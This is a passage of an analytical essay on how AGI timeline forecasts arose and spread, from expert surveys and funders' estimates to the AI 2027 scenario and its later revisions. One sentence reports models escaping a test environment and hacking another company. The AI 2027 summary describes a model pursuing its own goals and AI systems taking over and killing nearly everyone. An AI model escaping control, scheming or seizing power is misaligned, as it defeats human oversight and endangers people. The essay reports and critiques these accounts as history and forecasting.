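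| Group | Answered | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
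| All (medians) | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty, though the most cited authors said only 5% and 50%. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates, and that the chance of human-level AI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, was higher than 10%. He also expected a shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence than they did. He warned readers not to make much of small samples and subjective opinions, and concluded only that human-level AI has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century.

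### Did the sample let the singularity back in?

Fisher and Severini argue that the survey still reflected singularitarian belief but concealed it. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the two pollsters had organised or hosted, and people who dismiss AGI are unlikely to answer a survey about it. If Fisher and Severini are right, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves but surveyed people who had been persuaded by them. However, they overstate Bostrom's conclusion when they say he found human-level AI "likely" by mid-century.

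Müller and Bostrom knew that the people who answered their survey might differ from those who did not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part, telling them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded. The two from the most cited group expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did, but three responses are too few to show whether non-respondents held different views.

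The 68% combines two very different audiences. Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, whose participants were often critical of claims about easy progress. Attendees of the AGI conferences, the group most likely to hold singularitarian views, made up 42% of the sample. Their median was 2040, compared with 2048 or 2050 for the other three groups. This suggests that the selection of respondents brought the headline date forward by about ten years. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", which 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

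Other surveys give a better test. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition to survey 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of the news website *The Conversation*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023.

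| Survey | Respondents | What the machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI authors | The same | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Robotics experts | The same | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Readers of a news website | The same | 2039 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
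| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Machine-learning authors | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors from six AI venues | The same | 2047 |

Walsh's result is the best evidence for the charge. Mainstream AI researchers gave a date about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's sample did, and that sample's date was much closer to the newspaper readers' date. A 2018 survey also supports the charge. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, questioned people at three conferences and found that the choice of conference affected every forecast. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI were more optimistic and less uncertain.

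Some of Walsh's twenty years may come from the order of his questions. His respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk before they gave a date. In the Grace surveys, researchers who considered particular occupations first, and then the automation of all of them, gave far later dates than those asked about "every task". Grace and colleagues suggest that working through examples may lead people to give later dates, though they do not know the reason for the gap.

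The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of respondents. In a 2023 survey, half the researchers were asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machines, and the other half for the probability by each of several fixed years. The first question produced an estimate of 17 years, and the second 34. Müller and Bostrom had asked the first kind of question. Respondents' backgrounds matter too. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74.

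Fisher and Severini are therefore right that the sample leaned towards early dates, probably by one or two decades. But mainstream researchers with no connection to Bostrom saw an even chance of human-level machines within their students' lifetimes. None of these surveys measured belief in the singularity, and people may attend an AGI conference for other reasons.

A representative sample can also be wrong. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The 2016 survey cites a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. But it also notes that long-run progress in many technologies has been quite regular, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats one picked at random.

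### Wait But Why

Tim Urban, the writer and illustrator of the blog *Wait But Why*, brought the argument to people who would not read an academic book. His two-part essay, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015), appeared on 22 and 27 January. The first part begins with a quotation from Vinge, then explains Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns with a joke about time travel. Someone brought from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock, but a visitor to 1750 would have to come from about 12,000 BC to be as shocked. Urban calls the interval a "Die Progress Unit" and notes that it has shrunk from over 100,000 years to a couple of hundred.

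The second part opens with a quotation from Bostrom. Urban draws intelligence as a staircase, with chimpanzees one step below people. A chimpanzee can see a skyscraper but cannot grasp that anyone built it, and a machine two steps above us would do things we could not understand even if it explained them. In an intelligence explosion, he writes, a machine might take years to climb the step above the chimpanzee, but only hours per step once it is above us, and later it might climb four steps every second.

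Urban sorts the people who take this seriously into camps. He puts Kurzweil, who expects superintelligence to cure ageing and solve our other problems, on "Confident Corner", and Bostrom on "Anxious Avenue". Urban also repeats the Müller–Bostrom dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075, but labels them the "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic" years, when they are three points on one probability distribution.

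Urban's memorable staircase assumes that intelligence is a single quantity with one order from bottom to top, but for decades computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at folding laundry. Urban also gives no reason why each step should be quicker than the last, which Hanson and Vinge had argued about in 1998. Most importantly, his two posts present Kurzweil's accelerating history and then the intelligence explosion, as though the first led to the second, even though Bostrom had insisted that the explosion did not depend on that acceleration.

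It is difficult to say how many people finished the essay or were persuaded by it. The blog estimates its reading time at 116 minutes. Urban sold printable copies of both parts, so he evidently expected readers to want to keep them.

### The first large gifts

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter gave no date for human-level AI, so researchers could sign it without believing in any particular timeline.

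Elon Musk attended, and within weeks he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. He had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter the previous August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so Musk's gift could have funded both for five years. By July the Future of Life Institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them at ordinary university departments.

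In February 2015, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a May email to Musk, later released in a lawsuit, he said that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Google had bought DeepMind, which Yudkowsky had helped introduce to its first investor, in 2014, and OpenAI's founders feared it as a rival. Musk, Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, with pledges of $1 billion, of which it received only a fraction.

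OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Its founders' reasoning did not depend on a short timeline, because if the first group to build such a system could shape everything afterwards, entering the race was worthwhile even if success was far off. Critics, including Yudkowsky, have replied that another competitor made the race more dangerous.

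### Ten per cent in twenty years

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants mainly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the organization would make the risks of AI a major priority that year. A later Open Philanthropy note restates the forecast behind the decision: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

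The number was a judgement and did not come from a model. The technical advisers Karnofsky had spoken with most were Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He wrote that they were friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He warned that they were relatively junior and did not represent researchers in general. Critics found the same weakness in the Müller–Bostrom survey, which had a much larger sample. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky said that his opinion of both AI risk and the effective altruism community had changed fairly dramatically over several years.

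A 10% chance was enough to justify funding because the stakes were so large. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives only a "nontrivial probability" within twenty years, "with enormous global consequences". Suppose a project helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036. At 10%, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if the arrival were certain, but if the benefit is large enough, that tenth still beats most other uses of the money. Doubling the probability only doubles the value. The expected date therefore affects what such a funder supports more than whether it gives at all. If AI is ten years away, it makes sense to pay people who can start now, and if it is forty years away, to train students. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made its best-known grant of the period, $30 million to OpenAI over three years.

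### Cotra's calculation

By 2020 the funder wanted a firmer basis for its AI timelines, and Ajeya Cotra wrote a report that provided one. She estimated the computing needed to train a system, which Kurzweil had left out and which is much more than the amount he had estimated for running a brain.

She used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. The lowest was the computing that a person's brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much training a neural network of roughly a brain's power might need. She then projected how computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. She took the chance of transformative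 AI by a given year to be roughly the chance that somebody could afford enough training by then.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trends combine. If budgets double every two years, and the price of computing and the amount a task requires each halve every two and a half years, the computing developers can afford, relative to what the task requires, doubles 1.3 times a year. A millionfold shortfall is 20 doublings, which takes about 15 years. A shortfall of ten billion is 33 doublings, or about 26 years. At two doublings a year, the waits are 10 and 17 years.

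Cotra's median estimate was about 2050. Her method improved on Kurzweil's because she stated her uncertainty and let readers change each assumption. But she still treated computing power as the main obstacle, and her anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude.

### Did long timelines hold back the money?

Five years later, the report was at the centre of a dispute. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had settled on a median timeline of thirty years or more and a risk of ruin below 10%, and that these mistaken beliefs had controlled its funding. He said its staff had told him that his institute should address those premises if it wanted a grant. He compared Cotra, who gave early arrival a 10% chance, to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week.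 He asked for evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines had real power over funding.

Several people who knew Open Philanthropy contradicted Yudkowsky's account of its past beliefs about AI. According to one reply to his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the funder aimed most of its AI safety spending at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than he described, because staff thought they could do more good there. According to another, a model by Tom Davidson that implied a fast takeoff existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, but a year of checking and review delayed its publication until after ChatGPT's release.

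The Oxford part of his claim looks doubtful. Someone who ran an exercise with staff of Bostrom's institute in 2017 listed their eight median dates for AGI in a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, sixteen years before Cotra's. Others recall a "timelines scare" in 2017, after DeepMind's programs had mastered Go and some safety researchers had begun to argue for five-year timelines. Bostrom had suggested in 2014 that a program might beat the world Go champion in about a decade.

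Some people with short timelines kept quiet about them. One commenter remembers a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the funder, who took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning about its danger. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since the public saw 2050 while some insiders expected a much earlier date. But a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry, written with Bostrom's institute, openly repeated the Müller–Bostrom date of 2040 together with its caveats.

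The two sides also disagree about whether Cotra's estimate was bad. Yudkowsky says it was obviously wrong when she made it. One commenter changed the values in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first, and the commenter replied that working with the model had changed their intuitions. Cotra did foresee billion-dollar training runs by 2025, whereas a panel of experienced forecasters, asked in 2022, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Another participant points out that her definition required the world economy to grow 20–30% a year, and still considers 2045 reasonable for that.

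Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that people with shorter timelines had no power over grants, is wrong unless the staff who replied misremember their own work. It is still plausible that applicants heard "2050" and shaped their proposals to fit, as he says his institute was told to do. Determining whether earlier dates would have led to larger gifts would require the funder's records of what it turned down and why, rather than people's memories.

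### The sceptics and the replies

In late 2014 Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people mistook real progress on one ability, such as recognising images, for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

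Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, attacked the concept of superintelligence. Bostrom had named speed as one form of it, and Wilks (2019) objected that calculators have been extremely fast for decades without anyone thinking them intelligent. He added that very fast trading programs have made fortunes, but a very fast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success. This is a fair point about jobs that depend on other people's pace, but it is weaker against a machine that designs software, where little of the work has to wait for a human.

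Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute funded by Paul Allen, tried to refute Bostrom with a survey of his own. In March 2016, according to Walsh, he asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied, including Brooks. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni published the result under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But he had asked about dates, not threats, and three quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would also have had to choose "more than 25 years", since they expected human-level machines around 2040 and superintelligence some time later.

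Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Ng in 2019 that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng's joke only works if nobody is going there yet, whereas companies were already spending heavily to reach human-level AI. Bostrom answered that the danger deserves attention even if its probability is moderately small. That is a good reply to anyone who says only that the date is far off, but a weaker one to Brooks, who doubted that the work then under way led towards such a machine at all. Goertzel, who expected AGI sooner than most, objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown only that a catastrophe was possible, and that people then talked as if the two had shown it to be likely.

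Given the gap between experts and the public, Walsh wanted researchers to dampen expectations, because earlier disappointments had led to "winters" in which AI funding dried up. Over the next six years, experts' forecasts moved towards the public's instead. Grace and colleagues found that the date researchers forecast for human-level machines shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the twelve months after ChatGPT's release.

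## How short timelines spread online, 2022–2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people encountered short timelines, the belief that AGI or superintelligence is probably only a few years away, on forums, podcasts and social media rather than in surveys of AI researchers. The forecasts they saw usually gave a single year. These claims partly reflected a real change in expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues find that over five years expert forecasts of AGI moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Later dates in the same research attracted much less notice, including the researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour, which moved from 2164 to 2116.

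### Reddit and Metaculus

The best-known gathering place was r/singularity, a Reddit forum that is much older than ChatGPT and had more than three million subscribers by 2025. Many users display beside their names the years in which they expect AGI and superintelligence, and a thread each New Year collects users' predictions. Users get excited when a new model comes out and complain that progress has stalled after a few quiet months. Some who found the forum too hostile to AI moved to r/accelerate, which excludes people who want to slow AI development.

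There seems to be no good study of r/singularity, so nobody can say with confidence how its mood changed or how many people it persuaded. Subscriber totals include people who joined and never returned. A study could sensibly start with the New Year prediction threads, although people who post a date are probably more enthusiastic than those who only read.

Metaculus, the forecasting site, supplied numbers that looked more authoritative. In mid-2025 its users' median date for "weakly general AI" was January 2027, and people quoted this as the date of AGI. But the criteria for "weakly general AI" are much easier to meet. A single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. A system could do all of this and still be unable to do a person's job. A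 second Metaculus question adds harder requirements, including assembling a model car, and its median was several years later.

A LessWrong commenter complained that AI safety advocates cited the easier Metaculus question, about weakly general AI, as evidence that experts expected human-level AGI within a few years. Another replied that weakly general AI does imply human-level AGI soon afterwards. That may be right, but the people who answered the Metaculus question had not forecast it. They are also not a sample of experts, since anyone can join the site.

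### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays with its own website. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said the forecast required only a belief in straight lines on a graph.

Aschenbrenner's trend lines measure effective compute, which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. He estimated that developers' computing power was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together, these multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. A jump of about that size had separated GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He projected another such jump by 2027. He thought AI could then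 do the work of AI researchers, and hundreds of millions of copies might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If each trend ran at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the 10,000-fold increase would take until late 2029. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker than the arithmetic, because GPT-4 could pass exams that a high-school student would fail but could not keep track of a week's work, which most students can do. Aschenbrenner expected developers to remove such limits by giving models memory, tools and time to think. He called this "unhobbling" and admitted that it was hard to measure. Coding agents have since supported his prediction to a considerable extent.

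He also thought that spending could not keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030, so AGI would come either this decade or possibly much later. His forecast had an early peak and a long tail, and people repeated the early dates.

Like Good and Vinge, Aschenbrenner gave his readers a role. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen, and anyone who finished his essays could feel included among them. He also wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, and critics accused him of encouraging an arms race. He explained his argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an interview of more than four hours, which left room for caveats, but most people see only the short clips that circulate after such interviews.

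### Musk and Altman bring the word back

Bostrom had avoided the word "singularity", and for some years most AI companies did too. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes two uses of it from 2025. Elon Musk said on 23 February that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

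Vinge had used the horizon to mean a limit on what people can foresee, but Altman made several predictions. He expected AI systems to find new insights in 2026 and thought robots able to work in the real world might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman's use of the term kept little of Vinge's meaning except the idea that there is no way back. His prediction for 2026 was a good one, since on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

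In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, bringing progress that may be hard to control. Altman had described a continuous curve with no decisive moment, so the article gave readers a stronger claim than podcast listeners had heard. The remark caused more alarm because, a few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

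On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduced a news item about the statement. According to that item, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, a use of the phrase far removed from what Good or Vinge had in mind.

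Altman, by contrast, retreated a little. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December. Taken literally, his statements put people past the event horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just short of it in December. He also said he was not very confident that AI could improve itself without limits and leave people unharmed, and he called for restrictions on how fast and how far it may go. He declined to make a confident prediction even about 2029. None of his three statements gives a date or a test, so nobody can grade them as forecasts.

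Klainerman doubts that anyone has crossed the threshold. Present systems can improve parts of themselves, including some of the algorithms that train them, but people choose the goals and put the parts together. He compares this to chemists who can make many components of a cell but still cannot make a living one. The comparison is a fair warning against treating each automated step as proof that the whole process can run without people. But a chemist building a cell gets no help from the unfinished cell, whereas an AI company can use an unfinished AI researcher every day, so progress could speed up well before the process can run without people.

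*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links changes in the companies' dates to funding cycles and competition. It lists Altman's September 2024 prediction of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", a statement a month later by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and one by Demis Hassabis in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Executives do gain when investors expect AGI soon, but the list is weak evidence that they change their dates for that reason, because it compares different people predicting different things. "A few thousand days" is also vague, since 2,000 days from September 2024 end in early 2030 and 4,000 in 2035. The list also includes Shane Legg, whose date of 2028 had not changed since 2011.

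A predicted date can also spread on X without an executive promoting it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a seven-post thread. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Klainerman puts the thread at more than 170 million views within days, and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* describes shock waves through the industry and far beyond it. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the thread will be far smaller. Coxon was reporting what his colleagues thought possible by 2030 and gave no probability, but readers can easily remember the year and forget the "could".

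### Who wrote *AI 2027*, and what happens in it

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a forecast changing as it spread, because its authors recorded what they believed and when. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten praises the post as a basically reasonable history of the following four years, though it expected a surge of AI-generated propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was Kokotajlo's colleague on *AI 2027*, where he worked as a part-time volunteer.

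Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record, told AXRP how they divided the work. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined full-time in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

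*AI 2027* is a website that tells a story month by month beside a panel of changing forecasts, with research supplements. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating all coding at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China steals OpenBrain's leading model, which makes the race closer, and AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff notice signs that a model called Agent-4 has goals of its own, and someone leaks a warning to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

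AI 2027 then lets the reader choose between two endings. If the committee keeps racing, AI systems gradually take charge of companies, governments and robot armies, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down, the company switches to a safer design and people survive, with a good deal of luck. Its authors considered the race more likely. They included the second ending partly to work out what success would require and partly to avoid seeming certain of disaster. They had also tried to write a version in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not think of political events that would make it believable.

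According to early figures in the AI Futures Project's post on media reactions to *AI 2027* and criticism of it, nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, reaching audiences that share few other sources. A YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views, and Vice-President J. D. Vance read the scenario itself. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

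### The curve behind the date

Most visitors read the story, but some of its critics went through the calculations. One of the two timeline models used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. The model started from a length of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and estimated when that length would reach the level of a "superhuman coder".

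Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and another 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1, then 3.6. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

The table below shows the consequences, excluding the model's speedup from AI helping with research. The first two rows use the two main forecasters' thresholds, which are very different.

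| Start | Task length needed | Doublings | At a steady 4.5 months each | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, ran the model's code with changed starting values. He found that on the faster curve, making the task 80 times as long adds only eight months, and starting from an AI that could manage just 15 nanoseconds of work, an absurdly low value, adds only sixteen. He joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. A physicist who blogs as titotal then published a much longer critique, objecting that the model allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%, one of its most influential numbers, and that its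 creators had given little evidence for that particular curve.

The AI Futures Project admitted implementing the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way". It replied that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting faster growth concern systems that already have some general skill at long tasks. A two-month project may require few abilities beyond those needed for a one-month project. The team added that it had relied more on its second model, which estimated the gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing real work. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made several good points, and he changed the model, but he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

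The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a curve can describe a few years well and be nonsense outside them. But the critics had found that the date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all from what AI could do in 2025, which readers could not have known from the published graphs. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The story on the website still ended its intelligence explosion in 2027.

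Steve Newman, another critic, disputed the forecast that superintelligence would follow automated coding by a year. The forecast was based on an estimate that this stretch of research would take people about a century without AI's help. Newman objected that every part of the research would have to speed up by about the same enormous factor, and that a single bottleneck would ruin the estimate. For example, if 5% of the work stayed at human speed, a century's work would still take at least five years, however fast the rest became. In a reply the team endorsed, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that by the later stages AI would be better than the best people at every part of the research, so no part would have to stay at human speed. He granted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious limit. Lifland now gives a median of two years for this stretch and a one-in-five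 chance that it takes more than about ten, which moves him somewhat closer to Newman's view.

### How a likely year became a firm date

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2027, but his median was already 2028. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly. A footnote on the front page gave the authors' longer medians, but few people repeat a footnote when they share a link, and readers mostly remembered the year in the title.

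A reader's alternative scenario helps to explain why the median was later than the mode. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all slow AI down. The team replied that each might have a 30% chance, so none of them belonged in a story of likely events. If the three are independent, however, the chance that at least one happens is 66%. A scenario that leaves out every individually unlikely delay will therefore usually predict faster AI progress than actually occurs.

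Lifland says the title "AI 2027" led more people to focus on timelines than the team had expected. He was glad that many of them came to think AGI could arrive soon, as the team intended. Others fixated on the year 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

The misunderstanding surfaced in January 2026, after the team published a new model with later dates. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. *Inc* used the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the story, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027, and AI kills humanity in 2030 in one of the two endings.

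The AI Futures Project listed errors in the news coverage. Several newspapers implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and several compared the old modal year with a result from the new model that resembles a median. The project's website showed results from Lifland's settings, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, who is better known and expects AGI several years sooner. The graph was correctly labeled, but the team has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

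The real delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Counting from 2027 adds a year to the apparent change. Counting from Kokotajlo's 2027 to Lifland's median of January 2035 makes it more than seven years, but most of that is the difference between two people's forecasts.

The authors bear some responsibility, and they accept part of it. They had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so journalists in a hurry had few other numbers to compare. They also chose the title and kept it after the lead author's median moved.

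### Later, then sooner again

The project's record goes back to 2018, though the oldest figures were reconstructed from forecasts on related questions. The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
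| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast most in 2020, before ChatGPT, when he moved it from about 2050 to 2030. Lifland's forecast moved closer to Kokotajlo's over the next five years. In 2021, Lifland deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who choose to work on AI safety are inclined to believe in them. In 2024, he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been learning from their arguments or simply adopting his friends' views, and it is hard for a person to tell which of the two they are doing.

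In April 2026, three months after the newspaper articles, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed the shift toward later dates. It concerns an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

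They gave several reasons. METR had improved its measurements, and newly tested models were staying on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the length of the tasks an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. That second change was a judgement about what the goal requires and did not follow from a measurement. They also cited sales of Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

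The authors have also compared their scenario with events. In April they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They said that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their August forecasts gave dates only slightly earlier than April's, but the authors were more confident in them because Kokotajlo got nearly the same date whether he based his estimate on task length, company revenue or how much AI speeds up programmers.

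These grades call for some of the same caution as Kurzweil's, since the authors chose the measures and graded their own work. But they published their misses. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the leading American companies were less secure against attack than the scenario's OpenBrain. The biggest numerical error concerned public attention to AI. A single percentage for pace is also hard to interpret, because a scenario can be right about the speed of coding and wrong about how governments respond.

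The August dates are hard to compare with older ones because the team now forecasts when each milestone would arrive if only technical limits slowed it down. A law that paused AI development would delay the milestone without proving the forecast wrong.

### Why short forecasts travel further

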